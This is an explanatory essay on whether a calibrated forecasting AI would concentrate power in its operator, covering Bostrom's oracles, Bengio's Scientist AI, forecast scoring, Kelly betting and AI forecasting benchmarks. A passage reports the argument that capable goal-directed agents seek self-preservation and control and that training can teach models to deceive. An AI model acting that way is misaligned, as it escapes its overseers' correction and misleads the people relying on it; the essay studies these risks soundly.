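# Whether a calibrated forecasting AI would concentrate power in whoever controls it

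## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A forecasting AI is a computer system that estimates the probabilities of statements about the world. If a user enters the statement that a certain currency will lose a fifth of its value by June, the system might return 35%. It does not act on the answer. Some AI researchers want to build very capable forecasting systems instead of AI that acts, because they expect forecasting systems to be safer. Some of these researchers are also among those who worry that such a system would give great power to whoever controls it.

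Suppose a finance ministry has an excellent forecasting AI and keeps it secret. In March the system puts the chance of a currency crisis in a neighbouring country at 60%, while market prices imply about 20%. It gives that country's opposition a 70% chance of winning an election that pollsters call even. It puts the risk of a border war in the autumn at 5%, while the government's generals would have guessed one in three. The ministry sells the neighbour's currency early, opens quiet talks with the likely next government and avoids paying for a mobilisation. A hedge fund with the same system could also sell the currency and perhaps open the talks. If the forecasts stay better than anyone else's for years, the ministry or the fund might end up in charge or just well informed.

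The private half of this story is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who have adapted commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude for forecasting, usually with a scaffold, program code that sends the model questions and collects its answers. One of these people reported beating the stock market by 25%, and by similar margins the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The blog's author believes the reports but grants that the stock market result could be luck.

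### Terms

The operator of a forecasting AI is the person, company or state that chooses the questions and decides who sees the answers. In the example, the operator is the ministry, even if a foreign company built the model. But if that company can read the ministry's questions, it is partly an operator too.

A forecaster has good calibration when events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Of a hundred days on which a calibrated weather service announces a 70% chance of rain, about seventy turn out wet. This is a modest virtue, as the Brier score makes plain. The score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

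$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, *o* the outcome and *N* the number of forecasts, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Suppose incumbents win ten of twenty elections. One forecaster gives every incumbent 50%. A second gives 90% to ten incumbents, nine of whom win, and 10% to the other ten, one of whom wins. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.09, because the second is better at telling winners from losers, an ability statisticians call resolution. People who fear a "calibrated" AI in the wrong hands have resolution in mind too, since whoever controlled a machine that answers 50% to everything would gain little from it.

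An agent is a system that selects actions to reach goals. A program that trades currencies to maximise profit is an agent, while one that only estimates the chance of a devaluation is not (though a ministry could connect the two). Power concentration means a lasting shift of control over wealth, force or political decisions to a few people whom others can no longer check. A president who uses forecasts of unrest to arrest organisers before every protest, and then stops holding elections, has concentrated power, but a fund manager who has a very good year has not. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines the extreme form more narrowly, as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Even seizing a powerful government would not meet that definition, since no single institution makes all those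 decisions today.

### Prediction without goals

The most prominent proposal for such a predictor is Scientist AI, the project of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, and of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system with no aims of its own that builds explanations of what it observes and estimates how probable they are. They argue that almost any goal gives a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain control over its surroundings, since both help with nearly everything else. They also think current training methods are likely to produce such goals by accident, because models that imitate people can pick up human drives and models rewarded for pleasing answers can learn to deceive. A system with no stake in the outcome would have no motive to distort its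 answers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, therefore call their predictor "disinterested" and define its honesty as being calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so an honest predictor can still be wrong. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether the probabilities of current models are consistent with one another, lists Scientist AI among many safety proposals that rely on calibrated judgment instead of goal-directed action.

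### Where the worry comes from

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracles", his term for AI that only answers questions. He thought they were attractive for safety because they are easier to confine than AI that acts, and because their purpose can be comparatively simple. But he warned that even an oracle that works exactly as intended would be "a source of immense power" and could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. In *Superintelligence 15*, her reading-group guide to the chapter, Katja Grace also notes that an oracle might be misused even if it works.

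Bostrom concluded that AI designs are not easy to rank by safety, because the operator may be a danger as well as the machine. If the machine were the only danger, an oracle would look safer than what he called a sovereign, a system with an open-ended mandate to act in the world. But an oracle gives power to its operator, who might be corrupt or unwise, whereas engineers could in principle build a sovereign that gave no person or group special influence over the outcome.

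This applies only partly to the ministry's forecaster. Bostrom reserved the word "oracle" for a system with superhuman intelligence across all domains. Its operator could ask for plans as well as odds, and receive step-by-step instructions for the easiest way to achieve something, or even the source code of another AI. A system that only estimates probabilities, such as a 60% chance of a currency crisis, offers much less. Bostrom also wrote that an oracle could give a decisive advantage, but he did not estimate how likely that was.

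*Narrow AI Nanny*, by contrast, argues that even narrow AI could give a state global power. In its scenario, the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower first gain a lead in narrow AI. A worldwide AI police force then predicts what terrorists and other dangerous people will do and stops them. The state's power in this scenario depends on nuclear weapons and police as well as prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of it comes from the forecasts.

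Bengio shares the concern about his own system. In *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), a January interview for *Fortune*, he said that even a safe method could be misused for political reasons. That month, LawZero announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The board would have to help decide whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination".

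### The argument in three premises

Neither Bostrom nor Bengio sets out in these passages how a forecast turns into domination. For a system that only gives odds, the argument needs three premises:

1. The system would know things that its operator's rivals do not.
2. The operator could turn that knowledge into wealth, military success or political control.
3. Rivals could neither match the forecasts nor cancel their value, so the gains would accumulate.

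The conclusion that power would concentrate in the operator requires all of them, which makes it more fragile than it sounds. Somebody who finds each premise 70% likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain only about 34%. (The operator might of course come to dominate by some other route, but then the forecasts are not the reason.)

Premise 1 depends on the operator's edge, meaning the information in the system's forecasts that rivals' forecasts and the market price don't already reflect. If the system and the market both put the currency crisis at 60%, the ministry has an accurate forecast but no edge. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, argues that even the most capable AI will face limits on prediction and will not rid intelligence services of surprises, partly because the data are limited. These limits are a good reason not to expect perfect foresight, but they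 don't refute the premise, which requires only that the ministry forecast somewhat better than its neighbours. They would, however, cap the size of the edge. If the best forecast of war that the evidence available in March can support is 30%, and rivals already say 25%, the system can tell the ministry little that its rivals don't know.

Premise 2 is about having the means to act on a forecast. The ministry could use its odds because it had reserves to trade with, diplomats to send and an army to keep at home. A university department with the same odds on the border war could do little more than publish them. Forecasts may therefore most help those who are already strong. They may also be a poor substitute for action. A reader commenting on a published interview with Bengio imagined two armies, one whose AI answers questions about where to aim and one whose AI aims and fires, and expected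 the second to have the structural advantage. If that is right, an operator with the world's best forecaster could still lose to a rival with a good agent.

Premise 3 holds only if rivals can neither match the forecasts nor cancel their value. Rivals can match the forecasts by building, buying or stealing a system about as good. They can cancel the value without matching the forecasts, as when the neighbour's central bank notices heavy selling and defends its currency, or other traders see the price move and follow it. Access to forecasts matters as much as their accuracy. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) imagines a service that lets anyone type in a question about the future, as into a search engine, and get odds as good as those of a superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record). If such a service were in general use, the ministry might have almost no edge even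 if it owned a superb system.

### A different question from safety

The claim that a forecasting AI would concentrate power is about what people might do with the system, even if it behaves perfectly. It is easily confused with the claim that a forecasting AI is safer than a general agent, which is about what the system might do of its own accord. Good behaviour could even make the concentration of power worse, since a system that never deceives its operator is more useful to him.

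LawZero's researchers make this distinction themselves. The safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues does not cover people who deliberately deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways. The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues had already called for further measures against bad actors, who might turn the predictor into an agent for military or economic purposes. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power among strong actors and the loss of control to rogue AIs as separate categories of catastrophe.

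Bengio went further in an interview that Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, saying that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI was probably more likely than loss of control. Two things limit how much this supports the power claim. His stated reason was that he now sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, so his ranking changed partly because he thinks that danger is smaller than he did before. And the dictatorship he described relies on surveillance, mass persuasion and new weapons, where forecasting would play at most a part.

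### Useful, lasting and decisive advantages

Much of the disagreement over forecasting and power comes from using "advantage" to mean three different things. An advantage is useful if the operator does better than it would have done without the system, as when a ministry avoids a needless mobilisation. It is lasting if rivals fail to copy or neutralise it for years, so that each gain helps the operator make the next. It is decisive, in Bostrom's sense, if it lets the operator dominate all rivals. Concentrating power takes more than a useful advantage but does not require a decisive one, since a ruler can escape every check inside one country while remaining a minor figure abroad.

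Evidence of usefulness is by far the easiest to get, and people tend to treat it as evidence of the rest. A trader who beats the market by 25% has shown, luck aside, that the forecasts were useful over that period. This doesn't show whether competitors will find the same edge next year, and no trading record shows whether governments would let one fund buy up the economy.

The early atomic bomb shows that an advantage can last for years without clearly being decisive. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. In the comments on KatjaGrace's guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities before Moscow recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had come back from losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few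 more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle whether even four years of sole possession of the most destructive weapon yet made was a decisive advantage, so a better estimate of an election result should not count as one without much more argument.

In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave some idea of how much would be needed for a decisive advantage. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would still command only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to get away with seizing other people's. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the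 world by surprise. Otherwise, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. On his view, a forecaster that improves a little every year, in full view of rivals, is unlikely to give its operator a decisive advantage, even if the operator profits from it throughout.

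## What makes a forecast valuable to the person who holds it

Suppose the ministry with the secret forecasting system has also lent 100 million euros to each of a hundred foreign borrowers. Thirty will default this year and repay nothing, and the ministry knows from long experience to expect a default rate of about 30%. Anna, a forecaster on its staff, gives every borrower a 30% chance of default. Her colleague Ben gives 10% to fifty borrowers, five of whom default, and 50% to the other fifty, twenty-five of whom default. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the ministry learns nothing from Anna it didn't already know. Anna's Brier score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.17.

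### Why calibration is not enough

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed where that difference comes from. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) he split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes them as reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

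The sums run over the different probabilities a forecaster uses. For each probability *p*ₖ, *n*ₖ is the number of times the forecaster gave it, and *ō*ₖ is the fraction of those times the event happened. *ō* is that fraction across all forecasts. Reliability is a penalty for bad calibration, so zero is best, despite the name. Resolution is a reward for sorting cases into groups where the event happens at different rates. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so no forecaster can change it.

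With 30% of borrowers defaulting, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Anna has no reliability penalty and no resolution, so her score is also 0.21. The default rate in each of Ben's groups is 20 percentage points from the overall rate, which gives him a resolution of 0.04 and a score of 0.17. Someone who knew every default in advance would have a resolution of 0.21 and a score of zero.

The uncertainty term also explains why a low score can mean very little. If only 2% of countries have a coup in a given year, a forecaster who says 2% for every country scores about 0.02, which looks much better than Ben's score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this point about AI forecasters and compares their scores with the score a forecaster would get by using the base rate alone.

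A forecaster can even be calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibrated rain forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, with a procedure that uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration. They imagine weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. A forecaster who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one is badly calibrated, yet anyone who notices the pattern can tell from each forecast whether it will rain.

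Users can also correct a forecaster's bad calibration themselves. If borrowers default 40% of the time when a forecaster says 70%, the ministry can read each 70% as 40%. Foster and Hart proved that a version of this correction works as the forecasts come in, using only past outcomes. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that no such statistical correction improves resolution. A rival who obtained Anna's forecasts could not find out which borrowers were in trouble by adjusting them.

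But the repair needs a record of past outcomes, so it is easy for rain and probably hopeless for wars between nuclear powers. A system that is calibrated from the start has an advantage where such records are lacking, because the user can take its numbers at face value. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives a similar reason for wanting calibration, which is that the decision-maker does not need to know what information the forecaster had.

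### Choosing after the forecast

Resolution makes a forecast informative, but whether the information is worth anything depends on what its holder can do. Economists measure the value of information as the gain from choosing after the forecast instead of before it:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \mathbb{E}(u(a)\mid\text{forecast})\big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}(u(a))$$

Here *a* is an action and *u* is its payoff. The first term is the payoff when the holder sees the forecast and then picks the best action for that case. The second term is the best payoff the holder can get by taking the same action in every case. *V* cannot be negative for somebody deciding alone, since they can always ignore the forecast.

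Suppose the ministry can insure any loan for 40 million. Without a forecast, it expects to lose 30 million per loan, so it insures none. With Ben's forecasts, it insures the loans to the fifty borrowers at 50%, which would otherwise lose it an average of 50 million each. It doesn't insure the other fifty, which lose it an average of 10 million each. Its average cost per loan falls from 30 million to 25 million, so Ben's forecasts are worth 5 million per loan, or 500 million for the whole portfolio.

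If insurance costs 60 million, the ministry insures nobody whatever Ben forecasts, so his forecasts are worth nothing. They are also worth nothing at 5 million, because the ministry then insures everybody. Ben is equally accurate in all three cases. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) states that "information is of value only if it can affect action."

Another forecaster, Carla, gives 90% to ten borrowers, nine of whom default, and about 23% to the other ninety, of whom twenty-one default. Her resolution is 0.04 and her Brier score 0.17, the same as Ben's. But when insurance costs 60 million, she saves the ministry an average of 30 million on each of the ten borrowers she rates at 90%, while Ben saves it nothing. When insurance costs 15 million, only Ben's forecasts are useful, because the ministry can leave his fifty safest borrowers uninsured, whereas even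 Carla's lowest forecast is high enough to justify insuring everybody. The ministry can't tell from an accuracy score alone which forecaster is more valuable, because that also depends on its costs.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951), the statistician David Blackwell called one source more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever the stakes, can do at least as well with it. This is equivalent to a purely statistical condition, that someone with the better source could reproduce the worse one by adding random noise. Anyone who can do this can make every decision the worse source would have supported, so the condition guarantees that they do at least as well. The converse is harder to prove. Blackwell proved it in 1951 only for questions with two possible states of the world. Sherman and Stein extended the result to any finite number of outcomes, and *Equivalent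 Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* illustrates it with two sources answering a question with even odds, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Reversing a random third of the better source's answers produces the worse one, so nobody should prefer the worse. Similarly, Ben's forecasts are at least as good as Anna's for every user, since anyone could turn his into hers by ignoring which group a borrower was in. But adding noise to Ben's forecasts can't produce Carla's, or the reverse.

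*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) connects this to Murphy's formula by proving that a better-informed forecaster, in Blackwell's sense, has higher resolution. But a forecaster with higher resolution isn't necessarily better informed in that sense. Carla could raise her resolution a little above Ben's and her forecasts could still be worthless to a ministry that pays 15 million for insurance. The AI at the top of a forecasting leaderboard may therefore be the wrong one for a particular operator. For example, a general who worries mainly about rare surprise attacks might prefer a lower-ranked one.

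### Edge and compound growth

So far the ministry has compared its forecasters with what it knew itself, the 30% default rate. To compete with rivals, it has to compare them with what the rivals know. Siegert shows that resolution is the difference between the average score of a reference forecast and that of the forecaster after recalibration, and that the analyst may choose the reference. When he measured forecasts of European summer temperatures against a forecast based partly on the previous summer instead of the long-run climate, the same forecasts' resolution fell by almost half, because more of their content was already available elsewhere.

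A forecaster's edge over a market is how much better its forecasts score than the market price. For a well-calibrated market, *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives this edge in Brier points as the forecaster's resolution minus the market's resolution, minus the forecaster's calibration error.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out how fast such an edge can make money. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while bookmakers are still taking bets at even odds. If the wire is never wrong, the gambler bets everything every time and doubles his money with each game. If it is sometimes wrong, betting everything still maximises his average winnings, but the first error will bankrupt him. Kelly showed that the gambler should instead stake a fixed share of his capital,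 chosen to maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth, because gains and losses multiply over repeated bets. The maximum growth rate of his money then equals the rate at which the wire transmits information, as defined in Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

For a contract that pays one euro if an event happens, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, write the best stake in terms of the true probability *p* and the price *m*. As a share of capital it is

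$$f^* = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

and the expected growth of log wealth per bet is

$$g = p\,\ln\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

If an event has a true probability of 0.60 and a price of 0.55, the best stake is 0.05/0.45, or about 11% of the bettor's capital. A win increases that capital by about 9%, and a loss reduces it by about 11%. Expected log growth is about 0.0051 per bet, so the bettor needs about 136 such independent bets to double the money.

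When the price equals the true probability, both fractions in the growth formula are 1, so their logarithms and the growth are zero, however accurate the forecaster is. Near that point, growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge. If other traders push the price from 0.55 to 0.575, the bettor's edge halves, and doubling the money takes about 539 bets instead of 136.

The same arithmetic shows how much a small lead in accuracy can be worth. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a forecaster might beat a busy, well-calibrated market by only 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. A lead of 0.01 corresponds to knowing that an event has a 60% chance when the market says 50%. A bettor with that lead would double their money about every 34 bets, at least until the bets grew large enough to move the price.

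Forecasts are not independent if their outcomes depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a toy example in which a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of later flips will land heads two thirds of the time or one third. Before the series starts, the honest forecast of heads for each flip is 50%. But a forecaster who says 67% every time will probably outscore the honest one if the hidden coin favoured heads, as will one who says 33% if it favoured tails. Similarly, a hundred winning trades that all depended on one central bank decision are evidence of only one good guess.

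Kelly named two conditions for his result: the gambler can reinvest the winnings and can vary the size of the bets. A hedge fund meets both, but a foreign ministry mostly does not, because it may face only a few border crises in a decade and cannot adjust its stake in a war the way a gambler adjusts a bet. Each of its forecasts may be very valuable, but their value doesn't compound by this formula.

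### What honest uncertainty adds

A bettor has to choose a stake without knowing the true probability, so a calibrated estimate is valuable. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for growth that allows for error in the bettor's beliefs. Growth equals the distance of the market's odds from the truth minus the distance of the bettor's beliefs from the truth, with both distances measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The table applies this formula to the earlier bet, with the true probability fixed at 0.60, the price fixed at 0.55, and only the bettor's belief changing.

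| Bettor's belief | Share of capital staked | Log growth per bet | Typical capital after 136 bets, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 5.6% | 0.0038 | 168 |
| 0.60 | 11.1% | 0.0051 | 200 |
| 0.65 | 22.2% | −0.0003 | 96 |
| 0.70 | 33.3% | −0.0175 | 9 |

A bettor who thinks the edge is ten points when it is five gets no growth, and one who thinks it is fifteen loses about nine tenths of the money. Both do badly only because they bet too much. They are right that the contract is too cheap, and every euro they stake returns about 1.09 euros on average.

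Underestimating the edge does much less harm, since a bettor who sees only half of it keeps about three quarters of the growth. This is one reason professional gamblers often stake a fraction of what the formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that such a bettor acts exactly like one who stakes the full amount but believes a probability between their own estimate and the market price. For example, if the market price is 0.55, staking half amounts to treating an estimate of 0.60 as 0.575.

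Commitments other than bets work the same way. If the ministry's system exaggerates a 30% default risk to 50%, the ministry pays 40 million to avoid an average loss of 30 million. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that leaving uncertainty out of forecasts altogether generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

Even a real lead in accuracy can lose money under the wrong betting rule. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, describe an event with three possible outcomes whose true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The market says 80%, 10% and 10%, and a forecaster says 64%, 32% and 4%. The forecaster is dreadful, but less so than the market by the Brier score. A bettor who follows Kelly's rule with these forecasts still loses money on average, because Kelly's rule rewards a lead in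 the logarithmic score and the forecaster gave the likeliest outcome only 4%. Buying and selling each contract in proportion to the gap between forecast and price would have made money. Gu and colleagues proved that every scoring rule of this honest kind has a matching betting strategy, whose expected profit is

$$\text{profit} = \text{lead in score} + \text{divergence from the price} - \text{cost of moving the price}$$

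Because the middle term is never negative, a forecaster can make money without being more accurate than the market. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a 60% chance of happening and a contract priced at 50 cents. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, but it leads the bettor to bet against the event and lose money on average. A bettor with the 90% forecast buys the contract and profits on average, provided the bets are small. If they believed the forecast and followed Kelly's rule, they would stake 80% of their capital and soon be broke.

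Grady and colleagues gave five AI models from early 2026 the data and bookmakers' odds for a season of English football, and found both bad forecasts and badly sized bets. All five models lost money on average, with the best down about 8%. The main cause was that their probabilities were worse than the market's, though the bookmakers' margin of about 5% added to the losses. One model also wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never used it, and accidentally put 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

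An operator who trades automatically at a system's odds also needs those odds to be consistent with one another. If the system gives the government a 50% chance of winning an election and the opposition 60%, a rival with no forecasting ability can sell the operator a contract on each that pays one euro if that side wins, collect 1.10 euros, and pay out at most one. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models for probabilities of events constructed from stock returns and calculated the largest profit a counterparty could guarantee in this way. They found substantial inconsistency, which irrelevant details in the question could make ten times worse.

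### Private gain without public benefit

Every euro the bettor wins in these examples comes from someone else. Hirshleifer based his distinction between the private and social value of foreknowledge on this point. He used "foreknowledge" to mean knowing early what everyone will eventually find out, such as next year's weather.

In his model everyone has 100 units of corn now and will receive 200 next year if the harvest is good, which has a 60% chance, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim that pays one unit after a good harvest costs 0.3 units of present corn, and one that pays one unit after a bad harvest costs 0.5. Suppose one person learns privately that the harvest will be good. He sells his 80 bad-harvest claims, which he alone knows to be worthless, for 40 units of present corn and uses that corn to buy 133 more good-harvest claims. Next year he has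 333 units of corn instead of 200, although nobody has grown any more of it.

If everybody learns before trading that the harvest will be good, bad-harvest claims become worthless and nobody will buy them. Everyone ends up with the corn they would have had anyway, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for this information. Hirshleifer found that cautious people whose holdings differ would even pay to delay the news until they had traded, because an early announcement makes some of them poorer before they can insure.

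This changes once people can adjust what they produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can give up one unit of corn now to get either 25 extra units if the harvest is good or 24 if it is bad. If everybody knows the harvest will be good, they all choose the 25 and the community is better off. But if only one person knows, and he keeps it secret, he makes more by investing in the bad harvest. He knows that investment will be useless, but he can sell claims to the 24 units for 12 units of present corn, and claims to the 25 for only 7.5.

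The ministry's forecasts include both kinds. When it sells the neighbour's currency before a crisis, its profit is the buyer's loss. Avoiding a needless mobilisation saves fuel and working days without anyone having to lose. The currency trade is more worrying for the concentration of power than its social value of zero suggests, because it moves wealth towards the operator.

Hirshleifer also noticed that a speculator has a reason to give the secret away. In his example, the informed person does best by putting all his wealth into good-harvest claims and then announcing what he knows. The price of the claims jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, and he ends up with two thirds more corn both this year and next. So a trader may want secrecy only until the bets are in place. That is less reassuring with a forecasting AI, because publishing one forecast doesn't give rivals the system that made it, and the operator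 can again bet before publishing on the next question.

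## How well AI systems forecast, and how much they add to market prices

To know things its rivals don't, the ministry needs a system that forecasts better than they can, or at least better than public market prices. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the short-range questions that researchers can score. There is much less evidence that their forecasts contain information that market prices don't already reflect.

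### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute maintains ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in any model's training data. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions" from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. For market questions, entrants normally see the platform's price from the day the question set was built, ten days before forecasts are due.

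The human baseline comes from a single round in July 2024, in which 39 superforecasters took part. The AI systems have answered other questions since, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reconstructs the method from the benchmark's published code. For a market question in the main tournament, the benchmark takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the market's squared error on the day forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is about −0.017 (lower is better). An AI system that beats the market by the same margin on its own questions counts as being as good as the superforecasters. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark has to estimate their difficulty from how other forecasters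 did.

This comparison assumes that a lead of 0.017 was as hard to achieve in 2024 as it is now. Dominus checked whether a different mix of easy and hard questions undermines this assumption, and found that correcting for it would barely change the superforecasters' score. But if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, the same lead now takes more skill, and the benchmark understates AI systems' forecasting ability.

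In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and gives the results to several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, which is less surprising because those questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out base rates.

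"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weak claim because it leaves room for a modest gap in accuracy. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and got p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which are too high to reject that hypothesis. The institute says that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its extrapolation from 2024 gets less reliable with time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would allow a comparison with current human forecasts.

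Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the human baseline used in the comparison. The 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news comes in. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but this objection is sound. In experiments from the original Good Judgment Project, teams consistently beat individuals. The company also complains that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database settles.

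Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes an expert survey in which superforecasters raised another problem. New AI systems enter every two weeks, and if enough of them try, one will eventually pass the human mark by luck. That is a good reason to distrust the top place on the leaderboard, but luck explains the July results less well, because several developers reached about the same level. In those results, 17 entries placed above the superforecasters on an early ranking that covers only dataset questions.

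### Tournaments against living opponents

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. In its FutureEval tournaments, outside developers enter bots, and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that the Pros had beaten a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

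In the four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed humans by 9 to 20 points, and three of those defeats were statistically significant. By spring 2026, when Metaculus had 173 bots answering 297 questions, the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95% confidence interval ran from a human lead of about 4.9 points to a bot lead of about 2.4. The further change, to a gap of 0.26 points, is too small to count as progress.

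People do better against bots in individual scores than in team scores. In the summer tournament, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. With 274 bots and only ten Pros, luck should have put a few bots at the top if everyone had been equally skilled. But the human lead has shrunk here too, from nine of the top ten places in the spring. Combining more bots didn't help, as a team of all 274 lost to the Pros by about 12 points.

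The Metaculus Cup is a separate competition that anyone can enter. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. That July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, but compares Cup placings to exhibition results.

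The Cup also rewards persistence, which favors bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot run by Metaculus placed 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup. It also placed 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who finished ahead of it was in that group, and it was below average there. Metaculus's bots were also below average among such entrants in the next two Cups for which the analysis gives placings.

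In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The FutureEval results published twelve days later support the claim that a team of the best bots equals top human performance, but not that it beats it.

### Accuracy that the market already has

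A forecaster can match a superforecaster's Brier score and still have no edge over the market, because copying a good price is enough to score well. The leading AI systems on ForecastBench had market prices to work from when they matched human forecasters. The humans had prices too, and one wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

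ForecastBench converts scores on market questions into an index on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50% gets about 50. Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on that index by submitting the market price as their forecast.

| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own runs of models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same runs, with the price | 68.1 |
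| Repeating the price that entrants see | 70.9 |
| Repeating the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast from 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

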